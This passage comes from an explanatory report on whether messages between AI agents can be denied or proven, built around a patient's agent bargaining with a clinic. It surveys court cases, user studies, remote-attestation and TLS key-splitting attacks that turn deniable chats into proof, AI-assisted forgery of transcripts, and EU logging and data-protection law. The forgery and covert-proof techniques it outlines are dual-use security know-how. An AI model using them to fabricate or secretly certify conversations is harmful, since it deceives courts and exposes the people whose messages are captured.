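Collins and his co-authors also explain why a message can be deniable on paper and hard to deny in practice. The usual definition asks whether the accuser could have fabricated the transcript. A real judge may also see the accuser's phone, data from the messaging company, and whatever else is known about the two people. Let S be the contents of the clinic's phone after a real conversation with Ana's agent, and S′ the contents that the clinic could have produced without the agent. Let d and d′ be what the company's server reveals in each case, and let aux be the judge's other information. Leaving out the cryptographic keys, which the judge may also receive, the system is deniable if every judge J satisfies

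|Pr[J(aux, d, S) = 1] − Pr[J(aux, d′, S′) = 1]| ≤ ν,

where an output of 1 might mean "this conversation is real". The number ν reflects the rule that a court which remains unsure should decide in favour of the accused. If a judge accepts 95% of real phones and 90% of faked ones as genuine, for example, the difference is 0.05.

Whoever fabricates S′ can use only methods that are practical for the accuser, and the result for Signal depends on what those methods are. In Signal's normal mode, senders log in to the server before it forwards their messages, so clinic staff who can only use the app as intended can't make it display a message that Ana's agent never sent. The judge can then tell the real phone from anything the staff could produce, and the difference is 1, the largest possible. If the staff can edit the app's stored messages, they can make the phone show any message they like, and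 Ana's denial is plausible unless other evidence contradicts it.

So Ana's protection depends on how skilled the clinic's staff are. Collins and his co-authors say that editing messages took only basic technical knowledge in Signal's desktop app but advanced knowledge in the phone apps. Signal's "sealed sender" feature, which hides the sender from the server, offers limited help because each message carries a temporary certificate that Signal issued to its sender. To send itself a fake message from Ana's agent, the clinic would need one of the agent's current certificates. Having one would suggest that the agent had recently written to the clinic or to someone working with it.

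Email with ordinary DKIM signatures also fails the test, because the recipient can't produce the sending server's signature. KeyForge passes once the server has published the signing key. KeyForge+ lets the clinic request a forgery before then, but the server might log such requests separately from real emails, and a court could demand the log.

Security and deniability conflict here, because a sender can't plausibly blame tampering if nobody can tamper with the app. Likewise, if the clinic's agent keeps a log that the clinic can't alter unnoticed, using MACs instead of signatures does little to protect Ana under this definition.

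Collins and his co-authors acknowledge that the definition is only as good as the information people put into it. Suppose the clinic edits its messages on a laptop, copies them to a phone and gives the judge only the phone. An analyst who assumed that nobody at the clinic could edit messages would wrongly conclude that the edited messages were genuine.

### What people believe outside court

Unlike a court, Ana's employer may never hear her side. To find out how people judge chats in everyday life, Yadav and his co-authors surveyed 664 people in the United States. Each participant imagined being told that someone had spoken badly of them, and rated their trust in the claim from 1 to 10. When an untrustworthy person accused a trustworthy one, the average rating was 2.89 for a spoken claim and 6.19 if the accuser showed the chat in the app. Across all relationships, showing the chat raised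 trust by 2.28 points and a screenshot raised it by 1.78, even though most participants thought a screenshot was much easier to fake. Opinions about how hard it is to forge a chat correlated only weakly (0.114) with the extra trust people gave it.

A fake chat can also mislead people about their own past. In another scenario, someone claimed the participant owed them 50 dollars for a dinner the participant couldn't remember. When the claimant was untrustworthy, trust rose from about 4.5 to 7.7 after they produced a chat in which the participant seemed to admit the debt. Ana would be even easier to fool, because she didn't write her agent's messages and may never have read them. If the clinic showed her a fabricated offer of 2,300 euros, she would have to check her agent's records to know whether it was real.

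When Yadav and his co-authors asked people what they wanted from their own messages, 60.2% chose only non-repudiation, 12.7% only deniability and 4.5% only anonymity. The rest wanted a combination. Almost all (98%) could describe an occasion when they had needed non-repudiation, and 82% said it had been very important. The figures for deniability were 61% and 23%. Few people understood the description of deniability on the off-the-record protocol's home page. Given a list of statements about it, only 0.6% picked the correct statement and no others, while about 65% wrongly thought they had understood. The researchers therefore used simpler definitions and diagrams when they asked about preferences.

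These answers are weak evidence against deniability. Participants had worked through several scenarios about proving who said what before stating their preferences, and Yadav and his co-authors warn that this may have influenced their answers. The researchers also didn't seek out journalists, whistleblowers or others with unusual reasons to fear exposure. Someone who usually prefers provable messages may still need deniability when asking about a medical treatment.

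The people who wanted a combination are more relevant to agent design. Of these, 32% wanted to choose message by message, which is roughly what supporters of deniable bargaining with signed contracts propose. Only 2% preferred properties that change after a set time, as those of KeyForge's signatures do.

### Showing people that a chat is easy to fake

People may be more sceptical of chats if they know how easy forgery is. Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues, in *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, tested this with 600 people who played jurors in the bribery trial of a fictional governor. The prosecution's evidence was a screenshot of a chat in which the governor seemed to take a bribe. The researchers divided the jurors into six groups of 100, each of which heard a different defence:

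- The defence simply said that the screenshot was fake.
- Two cryptographers testified, in technical language, that the app left no cryptographic proof of who wrote a message.
- The cryptographers made the same point in plain language.
- The defence explained that the governor's app let anyone edit a chat, and showed a fake example.
- Jurors could edit a chat themselves.
- The defence said that the governor's staff had deliberately mixed fake messages with real ones.

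After the bare denial, 66% of jurors believed that the governor had definitely or probably taken the bribe, compared with 13% of those who had edited a chat themselves and at most 29% in each of the other groups. Many jurors in these groups thought guilt and innocence equally likely, and most of those voted to acquit. The experts' choice of language made little difference.

A second survey of 600 people compared three of the defences. Trying the editor worked significantly better than hearing from the plain-speaking cryptographers, but not significantly better than learning that the editor existed. A messaging company could therefore get most of the benefit by making forgery easy and well known, even if jurors never try the editor themselves.

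In this experiment, however, the screenshot was the only evidence against the governor. Jurors said that payments, witnesses, recordings or previous misconduct would also have changed their minds, and a real trial might well include such evidence. The researchers also told the jurors that the governor was required to use the editable app, so that using it would not look suspicious. Ana's employer might wonder why she chose an agent whose conversations were so easy to edit.

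The experiment also had no group that saw a signed message, so it shows how to make people doubt an unsigned chat but not how much worse the governor would have done if the message had been signed. The 2016 email leak is still the best evidence on that question.

In *Deniable Encrypted Messaging*, Rajendran, Yadav and colleagues (2024) added an edit button to a working copy of Signal that let users change the text, sender and time of any message on their own phone without affecting the other person's copy. Thirty-five students at a US university saw one roommate's phone in a dispute between two roommates over rent and gave their opinions. They then saw the other roommate's phone, which contradicted the first, and tried the edit button. The number with a strong opinion about who was right fell from 25 to 7, and the number who found messages in such apps at least somewhat trustworthy fell from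 31 to 6.

Rajendran and colleagues surveyed the students before and after showing them both the second phone and the edit button, with no comparison group. Seeing two contradictory records would make most people less certain even if nobody mentioned editing, so the study can't isolate the button's effect. Even after using the button, twenty students opposed deniability, mostly because they feared misuse, while six favoured it and eight wanted a mixture. Twenty-four wanted a way to freeze messages so that nobody could change them.

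Collins and his co-authors recommend an edit button for Signal. They argue that without one, a wealthy defendant can hire an expert to explain that someone may have forged the messages, while most people can't afford to. They think messaging apps should either make deniability practical for everyone or stop claiming to offer it. A clinic that hesitates to let its staff rewrite conversations with patients could allow edits only to enquiries and bargaining, and keep signed terms and medical records in a separate system.

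### Why judges admit chats that anyone could forge

In March 2026, Leiken and Park interpreted the court cases differently. They repeated Yadav's database searches for the years since that study and found that judges were still admitting chats. They think courts should admit them, even if every judge understands the cryptography perfectly.

A US federal judge can admit a chat as evidence without ruling that it is real. The side presenting it needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably conclude that it is what that side says it is. Usually the phone's owner testifies that the chat was their conversation with the defendant. The other side can cross-examine the owner, who risks prosecution for lying, and the jury then decides how much weight to give the chat. Alternatively, an expert can copy the messages from the phone. No witness then has to vouch for them, but the other side receives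 notice and can compare them with its own copy.

Courts accept letters and spoken testimony as evidence, although people have always been able to forge letters and tell lies. If judges excluded everything that someone could have faked, they would have very little evidence left. Leiken and Park cite the trials of Alger Hiss during the early Cold War, which depended on letters that he said someone had forged. The juries saw the letters and heard experts disagree about them, and Hiss was convicted. According to Leiken and Park, it is still unclear whether the letters were genuine.

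Some people think deniability is useful in court because it leaves the accuser without a signature to present as conclusive proof. The accuser has to explain where the chat came from and back it up with witnesses or other records. The accused can still lose, but has more to challenge. For example, if the copies of the chat on the two phones differ, the accused can point this out without knowing any cryptography.

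This answers the charge that judges admit chats out of ignorance. Leiken and Park also claim that deniability is valuable mainly outside court, but there is less direct evidence for this. They cite research on how monitoring inhibits speech, which doesn't settle the matter because deniability won't make people speak more freely if they have never heard of it. Yadav's survey suggests that people outside court readily believe a chat, even from someone they distrust. An employer can also act on the clinic's record without cross-examining anyone.

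### Three things that make a denial believable

Leiken and Park suggest replacing the yes-or-no question of deniability with a broader idea they call credibility, which has three parts.

How good a forgery has to be depends on who is trying to convince whom and how much is at stake, whatever technology they use. A crudely edited photograph might fool a few friends on Instagram but not the experts in a criminal trial.

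The second is how easily someone can produce a forgery that meets this standard. Cryptographers prove that an efficient method exists, but to use it, a clinic receptionist also needs software, skill and time, or the money to hire someone discreet.

The third is how long the system keeps records by default. Showing a real chat only requires opening the app, while forging one takes some effort, so people tend to assume that a saved chat is real. A conversation during a walk in the woods normally leaves no record, so repeating it truthfully takes no more effort than inventing one.

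Leiken and Park don't think any one combination is always best. A house buyer wants a contract that is hard to forge and lasts indefinitely. Ana's deposit calls for the same kind of record, but her enquiries call for one that is easy to forge and short-lived.

### When a language model can write the forgery

Agents change the second part the most, because a language model can write a convincing conversation for almost nothing. A coding agent could also help a receptionist edit the database that stores their conversations. Many ordinary recipients who, in Collins's terms, can't tamper with their records would then be able to, which would make their conversations more deniable without any change to the encryption.

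How much should this affect what Ana's employer believes? Suppose the employer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent contacted the clinic. If it did, there is a 90% chance that someone who wanted to expose her could produce a record of the conversation. The employer's conclusion then depends on how likely that person would be to produce such a record if the conversation had never happened. With p for this probability, Bayes' rule gives the employer's new belief as

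0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × p).

| Situation | p | Employer's belief after seeing the record |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages, which a forger could fake only with a stolen key | 0.0001 | 99.9% |
| Unsigned messages, when forgery takes skill | 0.01 | 91% |
| Unsigned messages, when forgery is cheap and common | 0.1 | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same MAC could protect Ana very little when forgeries are rare and a good deal when they are common. Omitting the signature lowers the employer's belief only from 99.9% to 91% in the first case, but in the second it leaves the employer undecided, like many of Reitinger's jurors.

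Tools that make forgery easy raise p only if people use them. The clinic has little reason to invent an enquiry from a patient, so its records would stay believable even if it could fake them in seconds. A blackmailer has more reason to fake a record, so the employer should be more suspicious of one that arrives anonymously.

The same ease of forgery can hurt Ana when the clinic has something to gain. If the clinic wants to make it look as if her agent offered 2,300 euros, it can use a language model to insert the offer and rewrite the rest of the conversation to fit. Yadav and his co-authors warn that people will trust a forged message because they don't realise that the app allows forgeries.

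Complete logs make such a forgery much harder to maintain. The clinic can rewrite its own copy, but the false offer must also fit the copy held by Ana's agent, the bank's record of the deposit and the provider's logs. If Ana's agent had offered 2,300 euros on Monday, the clinic would have to explain why its own agent was still asking for 2,200 on Tuesday. Leiken and Park expect the victim of a forged chat to notice it quickly because the victim has the real one, but Ana has the real one only if her agent kept its copy.

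Those logs would expose Ana just as easily if she denied a real offer. An innocent person has reason to want every agent to keep full records, but someone who needs to disown a real message would want them to keep none. Ana could be in either position, depending on which message the clinic produces.

Ana's agent could delete routine enquiries after a week and keep only what it signed, but how well this protects her depends largely on whether deletion is the normal setting. In one of the Swiss cases, the judges treated the disappearance of WhatsApp messages from a man's phone as a further sign of his guilt. A gap in Ana's records would not look suspicious if every customer's agent deleted enquiries after a week, but it would look like concealment if she deleted one conversation on the day the dispute began.

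### AI fakes in court in 2025 and 2026

Courts have already dealt with AI-fabricated evidence, mostly video. According to Leiken and Park, the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* tried to pass off deepfakes of real people as genuine recordings. A California court threw out the case in September 2025. Leiken and Park know of no forged transcript from a secure messaging app that has come up in court. That could mean that such forgeries are rare, or that nobody has caught one.

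Defendants haven't been able to exclude evidence merely by suggesting that it might be fake. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it. The defendant's lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video. The woman recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the Iowa Supreme Court held that her testimony was enough for the trial court to admit the video. The defendant in an earlier case, *Ojimba*, lost for much the same reason.

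It can be just as hard to prove that something is fake. A New Hampshire jury acquitted an influencer in the state's first deepfake prosecution, and *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) presents the case as a sign that it is becoming difficult to show that AI made a piece of content. If the clinic forged an offer from Ana's agent, Ana might also struggle to prove the forgery, since text contains fewer traces of editing than video does.

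Something artificial can affect people even when they know it is artificial. In 2025, an Arizona judge allowed a dead man's family to play a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed his killer. Everyone knew AI had made it, but a court later said the video had carried "undue emotional weight" (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*). US courts may get more specific rules on fakes. A federal judge in New York has been developing policies for fake audiovisual material, according to Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule*.

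Messages between agents have no images or sound, so a witness can't recognise a bedroom or tattoo in them. Ana may also be a poor witness because she never saw the conversation. A court would probably look for details that only her agent could have known, such as the days she could take off work. As with a disputed signature, it would also ask whether she paid the deposit and arrived on the agreed day.

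## Whether one side can turn a deniable conversation into proof

So far, Ana has been able to deny her agent's messages because the clinic holds the shared key and could have written them itself. A clinic that expects a dispute can remove that possibility in advance by locking the key away from its own staff, splitting it with an outsider, or having a company with no stake in the matter record the conversation. Ana's agent still runs the same deniable protocol and usually can't detect the change.

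### A recipient that can't forge

*Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* (Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan, 2019) showed how to keep the key in a trusted execution environment, a protected area in many processors whose contents are secret from all other software on the machine. Phones use such areas for biometric logins, and cloud companies offer them as "confidential computing", as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains. With remote attestation, the processor can sign a program's output along with a hash of its code. If the program checks who sent a message, the signed output will convince anyone who trusts the hardware.

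Gunn and colleagues tried this on Signal, where the conversation's key depends on gᵃᵖ, combining the agent's long-term secret a with the clinic's prekey secret p. A conversation is normally deniable because the clinic knows p. The attack changes where p is:

1. The clinic loads a messaging program into the protected area. The program generates p there and never releases it.
2. Ana's agent looks up gᵖ, calculates the key as usual and sends its offer.
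3. The program calculates the same key, checks the message's tag and adds the message to a transcript.
4. The processor signs the transcript together with a hash of the program.
5. Ana's employer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and checks that the program keeps p secret and never writes messages in Ana's name.

The clinic now has neither a nor p, so the offer must have come from someone with the agent's secret. Anyone can inspect the program, so it can also convince others, unlike a lawyer who generates p and takes part live. The employer can check the program's evidence years later. Collins and colleagues left live observers out of their model because courts examine past events. Attestation weakens that reason, since the program observes the conversation as it happens and the judge can read the result afterwards.

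Gunn and colleagues prove that the sender can't detect the attack, because the clinic's side of the exchange looks the same with or without it. The attack works even if the clinic's long-term key stays in ordinary memory, so a thief who takes over the clinic's computer in June can start collecting proof from then on, though messages from March stay deniable.

Some newer protocols also let the clinic use its long-term key to forge conversations. Against these, the attack works only if the protected hardware generated that key too and Ana's agent accepted it. A person might get suspicious when a friend's key changes. Agents are likely to change keys more often, and security engineers already want those keys in protected storage, so this defence will probably be weaker for agents than for people.

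### What the attack takes

The proof is only as reliable as the hardware. Gunn and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the protected area, and the employer has to trust the manufacturer's certificate. Ana doesn't have to trust either one, because the clinic is trying to convince the employer.

One student with no experience of Intel's version of this hardware built the prototype in under three months. Intel allows only approved developers to run such programs with full memory protection, which would hinder a small clinic more than a large company or an intelligence service. When Gunn and colleagues reported their work in 2018, Signal's developers replied that they "don't consider this a protocol issue" and didn't think it affected deniability in practice. The developers of off-the-record messaging saw the work as a practical reason for the stronger key exchange planned for their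 next version.

Signal's answer is reasonable for two friends with phones, who are unlikely to write such a program, but less convincing for agents, whose operators may already run them in protected hardware for other reasons. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that returns a signed report with each result. The report covers the input, the user's policy, the result, and measurements of the language model, the data and the agent's own rules. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes combining the IETF's attestation standards with packages of evidence about agents' actions.

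These designs are meant to make agents accountable, but a record of everything the clinic's agent received includes whatever Ana's agent wrote. The record alone would show that an offer of 2,300 euros arrived but not who sent it, since a member of staff could have typed it in. To prove the sender, the clinic would also have to move the key and the MAC check into the protected area. That is a small step if the whole agent already runs there, and the clinic has a legitimate reason to take it, since doing so keeps patients' data from the cloud company. The clinic could therefore gain the ability to prove what Ana's agent said without intending to.

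### Proofs about web sessions

A user can prove what an ordinary website sent her by splitting the key with an outsider. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, begins with a signature from the server but protects the data with keys that both sides share. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) points out that a user therefore can't normally prove to anyone else what a site sent her, because she could have produced the same protected data herself.

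DECO and a similar tool, TLSNotary, involve a third party from the start of the connection. Suppose Ana's agent wants to be able to prove what the clinic's website promises. In DECO, with one common type of TLS encryption, the steps are roughly these:

1. The clinic's server sends gˢ. The third party picks a secret v and gives the agent gᵛ. The agent picks u and sends the server gᵘ · gᵛ, which looks like any other public value.
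2. The server calculates the session secret, gˢ⁽ᵘ⁺ᵛ⁾. The agent can calculate only gˢᵘ and the third party only gˢᵛ. The secret is the product of the two.
3. The agent and the third party derive the session keys with a two-party computation, which lets them calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. The agent gets the encryption key and one share of the MAC key, k₁. The third party gets the other share, k₂. The server has the full key, k₁ + k₂.
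4. The two jointly calculate the tag for the agent's request. When the server replies, the agent gives the third party the encrypted reply.
5. Only then does the third party reveal k₂, so that the agent can check the reply.

With g = 2, s = 3, u = 4 and v = 5, working modulo 23, the agent sends the server gᵘ · gᵛ = 16 · 9 = 6. The server calculates 6³ = 9. Since gˢ = 8, the agent has 8⁴ = 2 and the third party has 8⁵ = 16, and 2 · 16 is also 9. With numbers of realistic size, neither the agent nor the third party could find this shared secret alone.

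The order of the last two steps prevents forgery because the agent gets the full MAC key only after the third party holds the reply, when the agent can no longer change it. The third party sees only encrypted data. In TLSNotary, it can act as a notary and sign a statement that others can check later, as *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes. The person who needs convincing can also take the third party's role directly, according to TLSNotary's FAQ, but would then have no notary's statement to show anyone else.

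All this looks to the clinic's server like an ordinary connection, although unusual timing might reveal it, according to an older version of the TLSNotary FAQ. A page about the notary server on TLSNotary's old website listed proving that you had received an offensive private message as a possible use, with a joke about the trouble this could cause.

The agent doesn't have to reveal the whole page. In one of DECO's demonstrations, a shopper proves that a site charged more than a certain amount without revealing a name or address. But partial disclosure allows a new kind of cheating. Ana's agent could type "the follow-up appointment is free" into the clinic's chat window, wait for it to appear on the page, and reveal only that line. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a proof of where in the page the text appeared.

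A web proof shows what the server sent, so it helps whichever side opened the connection. If Ana's agent calls the clinic's website, Ana can prove that the clinic promised a free follow-up, which she couldn't do with MACs. The clinic can't prove Ana's offers this way, because its server holds all the session keys and could have invented the offers. The roles reverse if the clinic's agent calls a server that answers for Ana's agent. If the two agents talk through a booking platform, either side can log in and prove which messages the platform displays.

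The clinic could be accused of planting a message in its own account. Gunn and colleagues address this for email accounts, whose owners can insert messages, by using protected hardware. The hardware changes the account's password to a random value that no human knows, then certifies only messages that arrive afterwards and that the owner didn't insert through the hardware. Messaging outside the web is also vulnerable to key-splitting. An article in the hacker magazine Phrack describes an attack on the off-the-record protocol in which two parties split the Diffie–Hellman keys between them.

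*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applied TLSNotary to agents. Many agents send their text to a language model on another company's servers, and whoever runs the agent can alter the reply before anyone else sees it. A notarised session shows that the reply came from the model company. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the first message took about 2.5 seconds with notarisation, instead of 1.8 without it. The 32nd notarised message took 6.6 seconds, because each request repeats the conversation so far. *TessPay* (2026) would use such proofs in payments, holding the money until the proofs show who delegated the task, what the model answered and which tools the agent used.

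A notarised model call is weaker evidence against Ana than it looks, because the clinic could put an invented offer of 2,300 euros into its agent's prompt and the model would return a genuine reply to it. Grigor and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator can withhold replies or present old ones.

### The provider's log

The clinic may not need any of this if a company has kept a copy of the conversation. Encryption between two agents protects a message only until each agent reads it. The text then passes through the service that runs the agent and often through a separate model company, so up to four companies could have a copy of Ana's negotiation. Running the model in protected hardware can keep the text from the company that owns the machine, but the same hardware could also sign the text.

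An employee of Ana's provider could testify that its systems recorded the offer automatically and that the company has no stake in what Ana pays for treatment. That would be more persuasive than the clinic's transcript. The missing signature wouldn't be much of an obstacle, because courts have weighed forgeable evidence for centuries, as Leiken and Park point out.

What a log proves depends on who keeps it. Ana's provider records what her agent wrote, while the clinic's model company records only what the clinic's agent passed to the model, and that text might be invented. The model company's log may still have a reliable date. If it shows the 2,300-euro offer on Monday and the dispute began on Friday, Ana would have to argue that the clinic planned the forgery before there was any dispute.

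Providers can also strengthen evidence by accident, as mail companies did with the lasting signatures that Specter and colleagues want to replace. An agent provider that signs its logs to detect intruders could likewise strengthen the evidence against Ana.

### What it takes to stay deniable

The clinic needs one helper to create proof, such as a chip maker, a notary or a model company, and it doesn't need Ana's consent. Deniability requires everyone involved to refrain. Suppose each of the four companies has a 90% chance of keeping no usable record, independently of the others. The chance that none of them has one is only 66%, before counting anything that Ana or the clinic might do. (The 90% is invented, and companies that follow the same industry practice wouldn't be independent.)

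Suppose Ana's agent says, in a message authenticated with a MAC, that she could pay 2,300 euros. The clinic could try to prove it in several ways:

| Route | Whom an outsider has to trust | What the outsider learns | Can the clinic start after the offer arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested messaging program | The chip maker | Someone with the agent's key made the offer | No |
| Web proof from a booking platform | The notary and the platform | The platform displays the offer as coming from Ana's agent | Yes, while the platform still displays it |
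| Log of the clinic's model company | The model company and the clinic | The clinic's agent gave the model a text containing the offer | Yes, if the log still exists |
| Log of Ana's provider | The provider | Ana's agent wrote the offer | Yes, if the log exists and the provider hands it over |

The most convincing kinds of proof are harder for the clinic to get. It has to set up attestation in advance, and it normally can't get the log from Ana's provider without help from her or a court. But a clinic that bargains with hundreds of patients can set up attestation once and use it with all of them, whereas Ana may book only one treatment.

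If the clinic prepares to notarise the conversation and Ana doesn't, she may be worse off than if both sides had signed everything. The clinic can prove that she was willing to pay 2,300 euros, but she can't prove that it promised a free follow-up. The clinic can also choose which messages to reveal. Her agent could protect her by notarising the clinic's replies, but then neither side could deny what it said.

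These tools also become more valuable as forgery gets easier. In the earlier example, an employer who knew that fake chats were common and easy to make was only 50% sure that an unsigned record was real. If attestation reduced the chance of seeing such a record without a real conversation from 10% to 0.1%, the same calculation would make the employer 99% sure.

### How much protection is left

When such proofs took months of specialist programming, defenders of deniability could reasonably point to the effort involved, but the delays of a few seconds that Grigor and colleagues report wouldn't matter in a negotiation over a medical treatment. Compatibility is a bigger obstacle for now. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, noted in April 2026 that current key-splitting tools support only TLS 1.2 or a limited part of TLS 1.3, the newer version. The roadmap from PSE, the team behind TLSNotary,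 listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused and a production release for the second half of 2026. A website that accepts only TLS 1.3 would therefore block some of these tools, but it wouldn't block protected hardware, which will probably be the most practical option for AI, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

The need for trust is a more serious weakness. Grigor and colleagues note that attackers have extracted keys from protected hardware, and the clinic may own the machine that has to be trusted. If the clinic extracted the key, it could sign any transcript. A dishonest notary could likewise give its share of the key to the clinic early. Ana's lawyer could raise both possibilities in court, and splitting the notary's role among several organisations would address only the second. Her employer is unlikely to demand such strong proof, since people readily believe screenshots.

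Ana could ask the clinic to agree not to notarise, attest or publish the bargaining. She couldn't detect a breach as it happened, but an attested transcript would be good evidence that someone at the clinic had broken the agreement. A clinic with a reputation to protect would therefore hesitate to use one, though a thief or an angry employee wouldn't. A notary could also refuse to attest conversations on certain sites. Zhang and colleagues expect reputable operators to do this, since in DECO the third party knows which website the user is visiting. The TLSNotary notary that Grigor and colleagues describe doesn't learn the site's identity, so it couldn't enforce such a rule.

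Deleting logs soon is a good way to keep them from being used later. Unless the law requires them to keep the logs, all four companies can delete records of routine bargaining after a week, and then nobody can hand those records over a year later. This also protects Ana from companies that never meant her any harm. Deleting logs doesn't help, though, if the clinic made a proof during the conversation and saved it.

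Finally, Gunn and colleagues suggest using attestation in Ana's defence. Her agent would refuse to talk until the clinic's hardware proves either that its messaging program will never attest to her messages, or that its secret key is in ordinary memory, where the clinic could use it to forge them. The first proof requires trust in a large program, the second in only a very small one. Either can stop a thief who has taken over the clinic's software, but not someone who controls the hardware, because that person can run the whole system, including the program that provides the proof, inside another layer of attested hardware. The defence also has to be tied to a particular device, but agents in the cloud may move between servers.

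Gunn and colleagues conclude that the only complete defence is to keep the sender's identity from the software. Two people can do this by comparing keys face to face, because a processor cannot attest to that comparison. Ana could read her agent's key to a receptionist over the phone, but she could ask about prices herself on the same call. It would be easier for her agent to bargain without mentioning the 2,300 euros.

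## Who can obtain the records and what the law requires

Ana's provider, the clinic and the companies that run their models can delete records of routine bargaining after a week only if the law lets them. Some laws require companies to keep records, others require them to keep as little as possible, and a court can suspend even a lawful deletion schedule. Supporters of audit trails imagine an auditor reading the records that remain, while critics imagine them being read by opponents in a lawsuit, police, employers and thieves.

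The answer depends on the country. Ana pays in euros, so suppose that she and the clinic are in the European Union and that her provider is an American company with European customers.

### Duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging rules, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working, throughout its lifetime. The article doesn't require signatures, hash chains or a copy of every message.

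Article 19 requires the company that puts the system on the market to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's official text of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both articles make an exception where other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. The software vendor Flux Point Studios points out that logs may have to be kept longer, because the period has to suit the system's purpose.

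None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended *Article 113* postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

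Even then, the duties probably won't cover Ana's booking. She isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use, and an agent that quotes prices and reserves dates isn't on the list. The clinic's agent would be on the list if it sorted emergency patients by urgency. If it recommended a treatment to Ana, it might count as a medical device, in which case the later date would apply.

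The deposit falls under older rules. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts, and PSD2, the EU's payments directive, as requiring transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable. They cite no specific clauses, and neither law requires the kind of record they propose. Sarbanes–Oxley requires managers of companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, but it places no such duty on Ana or on a small private clinic. A listed hospital chain whose agents can spend money would want to show who authorised them, but the law doesn't require it to use signatures.

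PSD2 does apply to Ana's bank. For most online payments, the bank must check two independent things, such as a password and a phone, and produce a code tied to the amount and the payee. A code for paying the clinic 200 euros won't work for 300 euros. If Ana denies authorising the payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly, and under Article 72 its record that her card or app was used isn't necessarily enough to show that she authorised it. The directive separated use of a credential from consent years before engineers made the same distinction for agents.

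Ana has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and payment institutions must keep relevant records for at least five years. The record of her deposit will therefore remain even if her agent deletes its own records.

### Duties to minimise and erase

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It gives extra protection to health data, which usually includes a named person's enquiry about a treatment. These rules bind the clinic and the providers, but not Ana when she keeps her own records for private purposes.

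Ana can ask a clinic to erase her data, but the clinic can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. German law, for example, requires doctors to keep treatment records for ten years after treatment ends. The clinic that treats Ana can also justify keeping her signed terms while either side could still sue. The two clinics she turned down never treated her and have no contract with her, so they would struggle to justify keeping her name with her enquiry for years.

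The AI Act's exception for data-protection law doesn't settle every conflict between the two sets of rules. A company with a high-risk system might argue that its general duty to minimise personal data lets it delete a log after a month, and a regulator might reply that the Act's specific six-month rule makes the log necessary. A sensible company would avoid much of the problem by logging fewer details from the start.

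Replacing Ana's name with a pseudonym reduces the risk, but the record is still personal data under the GDPR for anyone who can reasonably link it back to her. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of making that link. Ana's provider knows whose pseudonym it is, so it would have to treat the record as personal data. A clinic that saw the pseudonym but not her name might not have to, unless her questions were unusual enough to identify her.

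The same reasoning applies when a transparency log contains only a hash. As long as the clinic keeps Ana's terms and the random number that went into the hash, the hash is still a record about her. Deleting both comes close to erasure, unless the entry's time or identifier still identifies her. Blockchains are also append-only, and the European Data Protection Board's 2025 guidelines advise organisations to avoid storing personal data on them if doing so conflicts with data-protection principles.

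Deletion can also leave Ana without evidence. While the clinic still holds her personal data, the GDPR lets her request a copy, which may include the conversation in which the clinic's agent promised a free follow-up. This requires no cryptography. The clinic can't lawfully destroy the conversation in response to her request, but it may have deleted it on schedule before she asked.

### A lawsuit between strangers

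A court case can stop a company from deleting conversations even when the people who had them are not parties to it. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but under the order it had to keep them even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. The court rejected users' requests to intervene.

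OpenAI's duty to keep saving new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names protects privacy less in an agent's records than in most chats, because the instructions can identify the person who gave them.

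The preservation order didn't cover OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu products, or business customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would store none of their data. The last exception is the most useful for agent designers, because a provider that never stores a conversation has nothing to preserve. If a provider stores conversations for even a week, a judge could order it to keep them indefinitely. Such an order would also apply to messages authenticated with MACs.

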